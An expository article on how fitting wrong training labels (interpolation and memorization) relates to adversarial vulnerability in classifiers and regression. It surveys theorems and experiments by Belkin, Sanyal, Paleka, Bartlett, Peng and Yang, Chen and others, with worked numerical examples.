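# Label noise, memorization and interpolation as a source of adversarial vulnerability

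## Adversarial examples, wrong labels and models that fit everything

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as cat, ship or truck. A classifier that gets nearly every ordinary photograph right may still label a cat as a truck after an attacker makes specific changes to the pixels. Random changes of the same size rarely cause such errors. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to the effect in neural networks in 2014, and researchers still disagree about what causes it.

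One explanation for adversarial examples is that networks memorize wrong labels. Large datasets usually contain some wrong labels, and modern networks often train until they fit every example, including the mislabeled ones. A network that has learned to label one picture of a cat as a truck may give the same label to pictures very close to it. Few test pictures are that close, but an attacker can deliberately alter a picture so that it is.

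### Test error and adversarial error

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, such as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. Its test error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, where the input $x$ and its label $y$ come from the same distribution $D$ as the training data:

$$R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,]$$

For adversarial error, an attacker may first move the input. It is the probability that a random input has a misclassified point nearby:

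$$R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\exists z \in B_\rho(x):\ f(z) \neq y\,]$$

Here $B_\rho(x)$ is the set of points within distance $\rho$ of $x$, and $\rho$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Adversarial error is at least as high as test error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged.

*How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) defines both errors this way, against the label $y$. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) instead compares the prediction with a true labelling function $f^*(x)$. The two definitions agree as long as the test labels are correct. Theorists usually assume they are, and corrupt only the training labels.

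The choice of which label to score against has more effect. For example, inputs might be spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, with true class red below 7 and blue above, and a perturbation budget of 0.5. A perfect classifier has zero test error. But every input between 6.5 and 7.5 has a point of the other colour within reach, so the classifier's adversarial error is 10% when measured against the label of the original input and zero when measured against the true label of the perturbed point. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) adopts the second measure for this reason. However, true labels for perturbed points are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, so experiments use the first. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, showed that for the choice not to matter, the perturbation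 must never change the true class. That is a fair assumption for photographs and small budgets.

### Budgets and attacks

A budget has to specify a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, with brightness usually scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change every pixel by 0.3, which is an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. An ℓ2 budget of 0.3, spread evenly over the same image, allows a change of about 0.01 per pixel.

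The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start PGD from a random point within the budget. Each round shifts every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss $L$, which training minimizes, and then applies an operation $\Pi$ that pulls the input back inside the budget: $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$.

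PGD can fail to find a misclassified point near an image even when one exists, so the adversarial error it measures is only a lower bound. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. They acknowledged that the search could still miss isolated points with much higher loss. This caveat matters more than usual here because wrong labels might be expected to create small, isolated pockets of error.

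### Fitting every label

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, call a method interpolating when $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every training example, even if the label $y_i$ is wrong. The oldest interpolating classifier is the nearest neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example.

The label noise rate, $\eta$, is the share of training examples whose label is wrong. Most theorems assume uniform label noise, in which each training label flips independently with the same probability, whatever the input. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied this model in 1988. It is convenient but unrealistic, because people who label pictures do not make mistakes at random.

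Networks can interpolate even pure noise, which came as a surprise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one, and left the networks and training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training set but 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and got 85.75% of test images right. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels.

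Zhang and colleagues also scrambled only part of the labels, redrawing each one at random with some probability between zero and one. (With ten classes, a redrawn label is correct one time in ten, so redrawing half the labels makes 45% of them wrong.) The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level. They still learned from whatever signal remained in the labels, but test error climbed steadily towards 90% as more labels were redrawn. Later summaries sometimes omit this increase. Paleka and Sanyal, for instance, cite the experiments as evidence that networks memorize large amounts of noise without any increase in test error.

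Textbook learning theory guarantees that training error predicts test error when a model can reach only a limited set of functions. A network that can fit any labelling of its training images is not limited in that way, so the theory does not explain why it does well on real data. The usual explanation is inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training procedure to choose some functions that fit the data over others. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the puzzle is still open, because current accounts hold that training favours simple functions but no theorem connects that kind of simplicity to good predictions.

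In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) called overfitting benign when a model interpolates noisy training data and its test error still stays near the best possible. (Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because they take "overfitting" to imply bad predictions already.) A steady climb in test error, like the one in the partly scrambled CIFAR-10 runs, is not benign in this strict sense. The theory is also hard to apply to ordinary image benchmarks. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the results for neural networks require inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers per image and 50,000 training images. "Benign" also refers only to test error, so a model that overfits benignly can still be highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

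### Memorizing one example

Interpolation is a property of a whole model. For single examples, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a memorization score:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the training set, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without example $i$. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If networks trained on a certain picture always give it its listed label, and networks trained without it do so one time in ten, its score is 0.9. A typical cat picture scores near zero because the network can learn the label from the other cats. The score uses the listed label even when that label is wrong, so a mislabelled picture that a network fits will normally score high.

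Measuring memorization by retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs on a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They scored each example by how much more accurately it was classified by networks that had seen it than by networks that had not. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples included mislabelled pictures and outliers, but also atypical examples, which have the right label but look unlike most of their class. The score does not separate the two groups, and on Feldman's "long tail" account networks need to memorize the atypical examples to do well on rare cases. Scores from different papers are not always on the same scale, because some later work computes them from the loss instead of from accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through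 Composition* (2025), for example, reports scores as high as 80.38.

### One wrong point on a line

In a variant of the earlier example, inputs still lie on the line from 0 to 10, but the true class is red everywhere. There are twenty training examples, at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 10. The one at 4 is wrongly labeled blue, so the noise rate is 5%. A classifier that predicts blue at exactly 4 and red everywhere else interpolates the training set. Its test error is zero because a random input has zero probability of being exactly 4. But with a budget of 0.5, an adversary can move any input between 3.5 and 4.5 to 4, where it is misclassified, so the adversarial error is 10%.

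More data makes the vulnerability worse. With 200 training examples drawn at random positions and the same noise rate, about ten will have the wrong label. Test error is still zero, but the vulnerable stretches cover about 64% of the line on average, allowing for overlaps. Sanyal and colleagues describe this kind of classifier, which is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled training examples, and the theorems on noisy interpolation use much the same counting argument.

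Unlike this classifier, any ordinary network makes errors some distance around a wrong label, and how far they spread depends on its inductive bias. With the original twenty examples, the nearest neighbour rule labels everything from 3.75 to 4.25 blue, which gives a test error of 5% and an adversarial error of 15%. PGD would also miss a single wrong point, because the loss around it is flat and the gradient gives no direction to follow. Points on a line are crowded together, whereas in a space of thousands of dimensions, ten wrong points may have almost no other inputs near them.

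### Where the views part

One view is that fitting noise causes vulnerability. Belkin and colleagues argued that each wrong label creates a small region of error that random inputs rarely hit but an attacker can reach, and Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that fitting noisy data exactly also reduces adversarial robustness in regression. Another view is that fitting noise can be harmless. Bartlett and colleagues found conditions under which a model fits noise with almost no loss of accuracy, and Paleka and Sanyal constructed a high-dimensional case where a classifier fits the noise while its adversarial error shrinks towards zero. A third view is that vulnerability does not require noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved for linear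 models that an exact fit to clean data can be less robust than a looser one.

These views are not strict rivals. Sanyal and colleagues, who blame label noise, also say that removing the wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust. Four questions divide them:

1. Why do wrong labels hurt real networks so much more than the theorems predict?
2. Can a model fit noisy labels and still be both accurate and robust?
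3. Are human labelling errors as harmful as random flips, and how much of the vulnerability seen on ordinary benchmarks can they explain?
4. Does memorizing rare but correct examples cost robustness as well?

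## The case that fitting wrong labels creates adversarial regions

An attacker who can move an ordinary input onto a mislabelled training example will fool any interpolating classifier, whether it is a deep network or the nearest neighbour rule. The size of the problem depends on how many ordinary inputs have a mislabelled training example within the perturbation budget. That number depends on the data and the label noise, so theorists can work it out without knowing anything about the model.

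### Errors that are rare but everywhere

Belkin and colleagues made this argument in 2018, in a paper that was mostly about accuracy. They wanted to show that a classifier can fit noisy labels and still be consistent, meaning that its test error approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. One of their classifiers labels an input by a weighted vote among the nearest training examples, whose weights rise to infinity as their distance from the input shrinks to zero. At a training example, that example outweighs all the others, so the classifier returns its label even if the label is wrong. A little further away, the other neighbours can outweigh it.

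Suppose eleven neighbours vote on a point's label, each with a weight of one divided by its distance from the point. Ten have the right label and are about one unit away. The eleventh has the wrong label, and it outweighs the others only when the point is within about a tenth of a unit of it. In three dimensions, a ball of that radius has a thousandth of the volume of a ball of radius one. With a hundred correct neighbours instead of ten, the fraction would be a millionth. Each wrong label is still surrounded by a region of error, which Belkin and colleagues call a "basin of attraction", but with more data these regions can shrink faster than their number grows.

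Their theorem compares such a classifier with the Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the more likely label at each input and so has the lowest possible test error. Suppose every input has a nonzero chance of getting a wrong label. Let $A_n$ be the set of points where a consistent interpolating classifier, trained on $n$ examples, disagrees with the Bayes optimal one. As $n$ grows, the probability that a random input lands in $A_n$ goes to zero. Yet for any fixed distance $\epsilon > 0$, the probability that every possible input has a point of $A_n$ within $2\epsilon$ goes to one. In this sense, $A_n$ becomes dense as $n$ grows. Fractions are similarly dense on the number line, since there is one arbitrarily close to any point even though their total length is zero.

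To prove the density part, Belkin and colleagues cover the input space with finitely many balls of radius $\epsilon$. As the dataset grows, every ball keeps receiving training examples, each with some chance of a wrong label, so eventually every ball contains a mislabelled example. The classifier fits that example and is therefore wrong there, and every point in the ball is within $2\epsilon$ of it. This half of the argument doesn't require consistency. An inaccurate interpolating classifier also has dense errors, but testing it on random inputs would reveal that it is inaccurate.

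The location of the errors also changes as the dataset grows. For an older interpolating method by Luc Devroye and colleagues, the prediction at any fixed input never converges, even when the true function is constant. Belkin and colleagues point out that such a method misclassifies any given input infinitely often as training examples are added, and they expected their own methods to behave similarly.

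The size of the region that a wrong label corrupts depends on the method, but this size affects test error much more than it affects an attacker. Belkin and colleagues compared two rules inside a simplex, the $d$-dimensional version of a triangle, with a training example at each corner and a wrong label at one of them. The nearest neighbour rule mislabels about $1/d$ of the simplex. A rule that interpolates linearly between the corners and then picks the likelier class mislabels only about $1/2^d$. In ten dimensions these fractions are about a tenth and a thousandth, so the second rule makes about a hundred times fewer errors on random inputs. But both rules are wrong at the mislabelled corner, so an attacker who can move an input there can fool either one.

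One remedy is to stop interpolating. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the $k$ closest training examples. They found that the rule may be inherently non-robust when $k$ is small, but that its robustness approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier when $k$ grows fast enough with the data. For example, far from any class boundary, with 5% uniform noise, a single neighbour has the wrong label one time in twenty, while a majority of 21 neighbours is wrong about one time in a billion. But $k$ has to keep growing, because an attacker can look for the worst spot within reach and a bigger dataset offers more spots. Belkin and colleagues took the robustness of some non-interpolating rules as a reason to suspect that adversarial examples are a general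 weakness of interpolation.

They also noted that their explanation fits the behavior of neural networks, where random noise rarely causes errors but targeted searches easily find them. That is suggestive, but they ran no experiment to check whether the errors in real networks lie near mislabeled training examples. Their theorem also gives no sample sizes. Errors eventually lie close to every input as the dataset grows, but this could require more data than anyone will ever collect.

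### How many samples it takes

Sanyal and colleagues supplied a sample size, for data that comes in clumps. Suppose that most inputs fall inside $b$ balls, each with a radius of half the perturbation budget, $\rho/2$. Their theorem makes two assumptions about these balls:

1. Together the balls hold at least a share $c_1$ of all inputs, and each ball separately holds at least $c_2/b$.
2. Each ball contains inputs of only one true class.

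Suppose also that the label noise is uniform with rate $\eta$, and that the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \;\geq\; \frac{b}{\eta\, c_2}\,\log\frac{b}{\delta}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that interpolates the training set has adversarial error of at least $c_1$.

Any two points in a ball of radius $\rho/2$ are at most $\rho$ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball to a mislabelled training example in the same ball. The second assumption ensures that this example's label is also wrong for everything else in the ball, so one such example makes the whole ball vulnerable. The rest of the proof shows that every ball is likely to contain one. A single training example lands in a given ball with a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/b$. The probability that none of the $m$ examples does so is at most $e^{-m\eta c_2/b}$,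 which is no more than $\delta/b$ when $m$ is as large as the formula requires. Across all $b$ balls, the probability that at least one ball contains no mislabelled example is then at most $\delta$.

For example, suppose all inputs fall into 100 such balls, with 1% of the inputs in each, so $c_1 = c_2 = 1$. Suppose also that the noise rate is 5% and we want 95% confidence in the result. The formula gives $m \geq 2{,}000 \times \log 2{,}000$, or about 15,200 training examples. About 760 of them have wrong labels, an average of 7.6 per ball. With 95% probability, every ball contains at least one, so an attacker can make an interpolating classifier fail on every input. The classifier's test error can still be zero if it is wrong only at those mislabeled points.

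Most of those samples are needed only to put a wrong label in the last few balls. With 2,000 training examples, there is one wrong label per ball on average, and about 63% of the balls contain at least one. With 6,000 examples, 95% do. The vulnerability therefore grows gradually, well before the training set reaches the theorem's sample size. In this example, an adversarial error of 25% needs only about 575 training examples, of which around 29 have wrong labels.

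Real data may not satisfy these two assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal (Sanyal co-wrote both papers) called them "extremely strong" and saw no obvious reason why such balls should exist even for MNIST or CIFAR-10. As some evidence against the second assumption, they found that distances between CIFAR-10 images of the same class were not very different from distances between images of different classes, in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. A ball large enough to contain several cat images is therefore likely to contain an image of a truck or a ship as well.

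### Dropping the assumptions

Paleka and Sanyal proved a version that needs neither assumption. It uses a covering number in place of well-behaved balls. The covering number $N$ of any closed and bounded region $C$ of the input space is the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ that cover it. The balls may overlap and contain any mixture of classes. On a line from 0 to 10, with a budget of $\rho = 0.5$, each ball is an interval of length 0.5, so $N$ is 20. For a square with sides of length 10, in the ℓ∞ norm, $N$ is 400. With ten input dimensions, it is $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion.

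Write $\mu(C)$ for the probability that a random input falls in $C$. If the number of training examples satisfies

$$m \;\geq\; \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every interpolating classifier has adversarial error of at least $\mu(C)/4$.

The difficulty in proving this is that some balls in the cover may hold almost no inputs. Such a ball might never receive a training example, let alone a mislabelled one. The proof gets around this by ignoring the nearly empty balls and showing that the others still hold enough of the data. For two classes, it goes as follows:

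1. Choose whichever true class has more probability inside $C$. It accounts for at least half of $\mu(C)$, so on average at least $\mu(C)m/2$ training examples come from this part of the data. A standard bound on random counts shows that at least half that number, $\mu(C)m/4$, actually do, except with probability $\delta/2$.
2. Cover the chosen class's part of $C$ with $N$ balls of radius $\rho/2$. Discard every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of that part's probability. Since there are at most $N$ discarded balls, they hold less than half of the probability between them, and the remaining balls cover at least half.
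3. Consider one of the remaining balls. Each training example from the chosen class has a probability of at least $\eta/(2N)$ of landing in it with a wrong label. The probability that none of them does is at most $(1-\eta/2N)^{\mu(C)m/4}$, and the required value of $m$ makes this no larger than $\delta/(2N)$.
4. Apply the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. With at most $N$ balls, the probability that any of them lacks a mislabelled example is at most $\delta/2$.
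5. Every input of the chosen class in one of these balls is now within $\rho$ of a mislabelled example from its own class. An interpolating classifier gives that example the wrong label, so the input is vulnerable. These inputs make up at least half of the chosen class's part of $C$, which is itself at least half of $\mu(C)$. Together that gives $\mu(C)/4$.

The proof does not count inputs of the other class that fall in a ball, so it does not need to assume that each ball contains only one class. The second step ignores nearly empty balls, which removes the need to assume that every ball holds a decent share of the inputs.

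The general theorem gives a weaker result for the 100 balls in the earlier example. If the balls are far enough apart that no smaller cover exists, the formula gives $m \geq 16{,}000 \times \log 4{,}000$, or about 133,000 training examples. That is almost nine times as many as before, and the guaranteed adversarial error falls from 100% to 25%. A factor of 8 in this increase comes from the first two steps of the proof, which can rely on only a quarter of the training examples and on balls that may be only half as full as the average one. The 25% comes from counting one class out of two and then allowing for half of that class to lie in nearly empty balls. The theorem needs these precautions because it has to hold for every distribution. They are unnecessary in the example, where 133,000 training examples would put about 66 wrong labels in each ball and the true adversarial error would almost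 certainly be 100%.

With uneven data, the newer theorem can instead require fewer samples. Suppose that one of the 100 balls holds only 0.01% of the inputs. The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, if applied to all 100 balls, must then use $c_2 = 0.01$, which raises the required number of samples to about 1.5 million. The newer theorem still requires only 133,000. Anyone using the older theorem could leave out the small ball by hand, and the second step of the new proof does this systematically.

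The region $C$ can contain only part of the data. A smaller region gives a weaker guarantee but may need far fewer samples. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which most inputs are spread evenly over a large cube, while a minority sit in a tiny cube in one corner. Suppose the minority is 20% of the inputs and the tiny cube has sides of length $\rho$. In the ℓ∞ norm, a single ball of radius $\rho/2$ covers the tiny cube, so $N$ is 1. With 5% label noise, about 3,000 training examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an adversarial error of at least 5%, however many dimensions the inputs have. If $C$ were the large cube instead, the number of samples needed would grow exponentially with the dimension.

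Even a perfect classifier may be vulnerable on inputs near the true boundary between two classes. Paleka and Sanyal suggest leaving these inputs out of $C$ and adding their share to the bound afterwards, so that the harm from wrong labels is added to the vulnerability that was already present.

The theorem is informative about real data only if a good share of the inputs lie in a region that a modest number of small balls can cover. If images instead fill the whole space of possible pixel values, the theorem requires a sample far larger than any dataset.

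### The same argument for predicting numbers

The argument carries over to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Peng and Yang assume that each training value is the true value plus Gaussian noise, and that the true function is reasonably smooth. They measure adversarial error as the squared error at the worst point within the budget. An interpolating model has to pass through every noisy training value, so the attacker can move an input to whichever training example within reach has the largest noise. Every method suffers some loss under attack, because the true function itself changes from place to place. Peng and Yang proved that interpolation adds a further cost of at least the order of

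$$\int \mathbb{E}\,\max_{i:\,x_i \in B_\rho(x)} \xi_i^{\,2}\;dx,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise in the $i$-th training value and the maximum runs over the training examples within distance $\rho$ of $x$. They also constructed interpolating models that achieve this bound, up to a constant factor, so the cost is unavoidable but need not be any worse.

This extra error depends on $n\rho^d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the number of input dimensions. Up to a constant, $n\rho^d$ is the number of training examples an attacker can reach from a typical input. When this number is much smaller than one, the extra error is roughly proportional to it. Once it reaches about one, the adversarial error stops falling as more data arrives. Once it exceeds a multiple of $\log n$, the adversarial error grows slowly but without limit, because the largest noise value is bigger among many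 examples than among a few. A model that always predicts zero would eventually do better. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. It is the regression version of adding training examples on a line, where new data brings new wrong labels.

Their simulations isolate the effect of fitting noise. In one, they fitted a smooth curve to 80 noisy points with inputs between −2 and 2. They then made copies of the curve that differed from it only at the training points, where they moved it towards the noisy values. Without an attack, the original and altered curves all had a median error of 0.072. Under an attack that could shift the input by 0.05, the original's error rose to 0.158. A curve that came within about 0.9 of every noisy value had an error of 0.203, and one that came within 0.3 had an error of 0.489, about three times the original's.

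The error of a more natural interpolating method, which like the weighted vote gives unlimited weight to the nearest point, rose from 0.093 without an attack to 0.827 with one. Peng and Yang also saw the curse of sample size in another simulation, with a budget of 0.1. When they increased the training set from 80 points to 300, the adversarial error of the smooth curve fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while that of the interpolating method rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

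They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. With only weight and horsepower as inputs, the ordinary test error rose by 14% between the 30th and the 1,000th pass over the training data, as the network fitted the training values more closely. The adversarial error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, when an attacker could change each input by up to a tenth of its range. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations, because longer training changes a network in many ways and nobody knows how much of the scatter in the fuel figures is noise. With seven inputs instead of two, the adversarial error grew less sharply. This is also consistent with the theory, since data points lie further apart in more dimensions and an attacker can reach fewer of them.

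### From the theorems to real networks

The theorems apply only to models that fit the wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found several mislabeled examples in MNIST and CIFAR, and found that networks trained to resist attacks did not fit some of them. This is consistent with a conflict between fitting wrong labels and resisting attacks, but it does not show how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from the wrong labels.

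The theorems also require that the attacker can reach a mislabelled example, and a made-up dataset shows how delicate that condition is with images. The dataset contains 2,000 copies each of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, with Gaussian noise added to the pixels of every copy. Flipping 5% of the labels at random leaves about 100 mislabelled copies of each digit. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, so it can change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white.

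An attacker can land exactly on a mislabelled copy only if the starting input is within 0.25 of it on all 784 pixels. If the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, two copies of the same image are that close about 73% of the time. A typical input then has dozens of mislabelled copies within reach, so any interpolating classifier is vulnerable almost everywhere. If the standard deviation is 0.1, two copies are still that close on any one pixel about 92% of the time, but the chance that they are that close on every pixel is less than one in $10^{27}$, so the mislabelled training examples are effectively out of the attacker's reach.

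The theorems count only inputs that can be perturbed into a mislabelled example, so they do not guarantee any vulnerability on the noisier of these two datasets. A classifier that was wrong only at the mislabelled copies would be robust on that dataset. If the flipped labels made a real network vulnerable on such data, the network would have to make errors well beyond the mislabelled points, which fitting those points does not require.

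## The case that fitting noise can be harmless

If mislabelled training examples lie out of an attacker's reach, as they often do in thousands of dimensions, a model could fit every wrong label and still classify correctly almost every input the attacker can reach. The clearest evidence for this possibility comes from linear models, where theorists can calculate where the noise ends up in the fitted model. A separate theorem, the law of robustness, concerns how many parameters a model needs to fit noise smoothly.

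### Hiding noise in weak directions

Bartlett and colleagues studied linear regression, where the true value at an input $x$ is $x^\top\theta^*$ and each training value also contains noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training values exactly. Bartlett and colleagues analysed the shortest of them,

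$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ lists the noisy values.

Suppose there are 100 training examples whose inputs vary strongly in one direction, with variance 1, and slightly in 10,000 other directions, with variance 0.0001 in each. The true value depends only on the strong direction. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 1 (10,000 × 0.0001), but the weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of around 0.01.

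To fit the noise in one training value, the model adds a multiple of that example's weak part to its weights. This changes the prediction at that example by the full amount of the noise, but changes the prediction at a new input by only about 1% of that amount, in a random direction. The 100 corrections partly cancel, so they shift a new prediction by a total of about 10% of a typical noise value, which adds 1% of $\sigma^2$ to the squared error. Estimating the strong direction from 100 noisy examples adds another 1%, as it would in ordinary regression. The model has fitted all of the noise, yet its test error is only about 2% of $\sigma^2$ above the best possible.

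The weak directions also absorb some of the signal. Here the model learns 100/101 of the true weight on the strong direction, a negligible loss. If the weak directions had a total variance of 100 instead of 1, it would learn only half.

The general theorem uses the variances of the inputs along each direction, $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$). Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions are left after the $k$ strongest, giving less credit when the remaining variances are uneven:

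$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}.$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both are simply the number of remaining directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \geq bn$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is a constant. This is where the strong directions end and the weak ones begin. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

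$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the test error, provided $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of $n$. In the example $k^*$ is 1 and $R_{k^*}$ is 10,000 (for any $b$ up to 100), which gives the same 2%. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of problems benign when

$$\frac{r_0}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \to 0.$$

The first condition keeps the total variance small enough that the model does not lose the signal. The second requires few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and the third requires far more weak directions than examples.

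These conditions can be hard to meet. With 100 examples and 100 equally strong directions, there are no spare directions to spread the noise across, and the extra error is of the same order as the noise itself. If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance, the $k$-th largest variance must shrink at almost exactly the rate $1/k$. For example, variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$ are benign only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. The conditions are much easier to meet with finitely many dimensions. Even if the original variances shrink exponentially, adding a little equal noise to every input dimension makes overfitting benign when there are many more dimensions than examples. The total added variance must be small compared with the number of examples, but not exponentially small.

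Other methods can also fit noise harmlessly in low dimensions. Peng and Yang cite a 2024 result by Chhor and colleagues on predicting smooth functions with $d$ inputs from $n$ training examples. The best interpolating method's test error shrinks at the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $\beta$ measures the function's smoothness, and no method can achieve a faster rate. However, Hao and Zhang (2024) found that the shortest interpolating solution can have unlimited adversarial error even when its overfitting is benign.

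### Wrong labels under adversarial training

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that a linear classifier can fit wrong labels and still resist attacks. They trained it adversarially, so each step of gradient descent used the worst perturbation of every training input within a size limit. A formula gives that perturbation exactly for a linear classifier.

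Their data has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. An input is

$$x = y\mu + \xi,$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed vector and $\xi$ is random variation, independent in each of the $d$ coordinates and without heavy tails ("sub-Gaussian"). The classes are thus two clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A share of at most $\eta$ of the labels is then wrong. The errors need not be uniform, and may depend on the input.

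For an ℓ2 budget $\rho$, the theorem has four main conditions, where $C$ is a large constant that Chen and colleagues do not specify and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure:

1. The dimension is high: $d \geq C\max\{n\|\mu\|^2,\; n^2\log(n/\delta)\}$.
2. The label noise rate is low: $\eta < 1/C$.
3. The classes are far enough apart: $\|\mu\|^2 \geq C\max\{\log(n/\delta),\; \rho\|\mu\|\}$.
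4. The budget is below a fixed constant, and small enough that some linear classifier can fit every training example with that much room to spare.

The classifier then fits all the training labels, and after enough training its adversarial error is at most

$$\eta + \exp\left(-C'\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2 - 4\rho\|\mu\|}{(C''+\rho)\sqrt d} - \rho\right)^2\right),$$

where $C'$ and $C''$ are further constants. The bound on ordinary test error is the same without the final $-\rho$. The $\eta$ is there because Chen and colleagues also allow wrong labels in the test data, which even a perfect classifier would get "wrong". With correct test labels, only the exponential term remains. It goes to zero as the dimension grows if $\|\mu\|$ grows like $d^r$ with $r$ above 1/4 and at most 1/2.

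The first step of gradient descent shows why this works. If the weights start at zero, this step sets them to a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the training inputs with the signs flipped for inputs labelled −1. Suppose there are 40,000 dimensions and 50 training examples, five of them mislabelled. The class centres are at +0.1 and −0.1 in every coordinate, so $\|\mu\|$ is 20, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 1.

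At a mislabelled example, that example's own term in the sum contributes about 40,400 towards the wrong label. The other 49 examples together contribute only about 16,400 towards the correct one, so the classifier fits the wrong label. At a new input, no training example contributes such a large term, and the 45 correct labels easily outweigh the five wrong ones. New inputs lie about 9.9 from the boundary on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the adversarial error is below one in a million even with an ℓ2 budget of 5. If all 50 labels were correct, the average distance would be 11.5, so the wrong labels reduce robustness only slightly.

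This is compatible with the theorems on noisy interpolation. In this example, two inputs from the same class are typically about 283 apart, so an attacker who can move an input by at most 5 has no realistic chance of reaching a mislabelled one.

The wrong labels matter more when the attacker's budget is close to what the classifier can withstand. If the attacker can change every coordinate by 0.06, this one-step classifier's adversarial error is about 41%, compared with about 3% if all the labels were correct. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker against such ℓ∞ attacks. As the norm approaches ℓ∞, the final $-\rho$ in the bound approaches $-\rho\sqrt d$, so the budget has to be much smaller.

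Chen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with 50 training examples and 10% label noise. The classifiers fitted every training label. When $\|\mu\|$ grew like $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, test error and adversarial error fell steadily towards 10%, the lowest possible with that much noise in the test labels. When it grew only like $d^{0.2}$, both errors fell and then rose.

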